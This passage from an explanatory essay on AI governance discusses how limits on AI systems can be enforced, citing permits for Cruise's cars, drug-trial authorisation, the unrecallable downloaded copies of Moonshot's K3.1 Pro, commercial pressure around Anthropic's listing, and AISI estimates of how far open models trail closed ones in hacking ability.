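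A limit is easiest to enforce when someone other than the developer can withdraw permission and the system stops working as a result. California could take Cruise's cars off the road because each company needed a permit to operate. European drug regulators have to authorise a trial before it starts. Neither Anthropic nor Moonshot needed a licence to release its models. The Commerce Department could restrict Anthropic's models, but nobody can recall the copies of Moonshot's K3.1 Pro that people have already downloaded.

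The evidence that commercial pressure led anyone to raise a limit too early is mostly circumstantial. General Motors had told investors that Cruise could bring in $50 billion a year by 2030, which gave the company a strong reason to seek to expand faster. Martin (2026) reported in *Anthropic cuts top-tier AI access after US foreigner ban*, published by Deutsche Welle, that Anthropic had filed for a stock market listing, likely in the autumn. This does not prove that the listing influenced the release of Fable 5.

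Competition also limits how long a careful developer can protect others by withholding a model. AISI estimated in July that the best open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in hacking ability, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Its December tests suggest the gap has stayed about the same. If one company withholds a dangerous ability, defenders may have only those few months before another company publishes a model with the same ability. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open models to match today's best closed ones during 2027.
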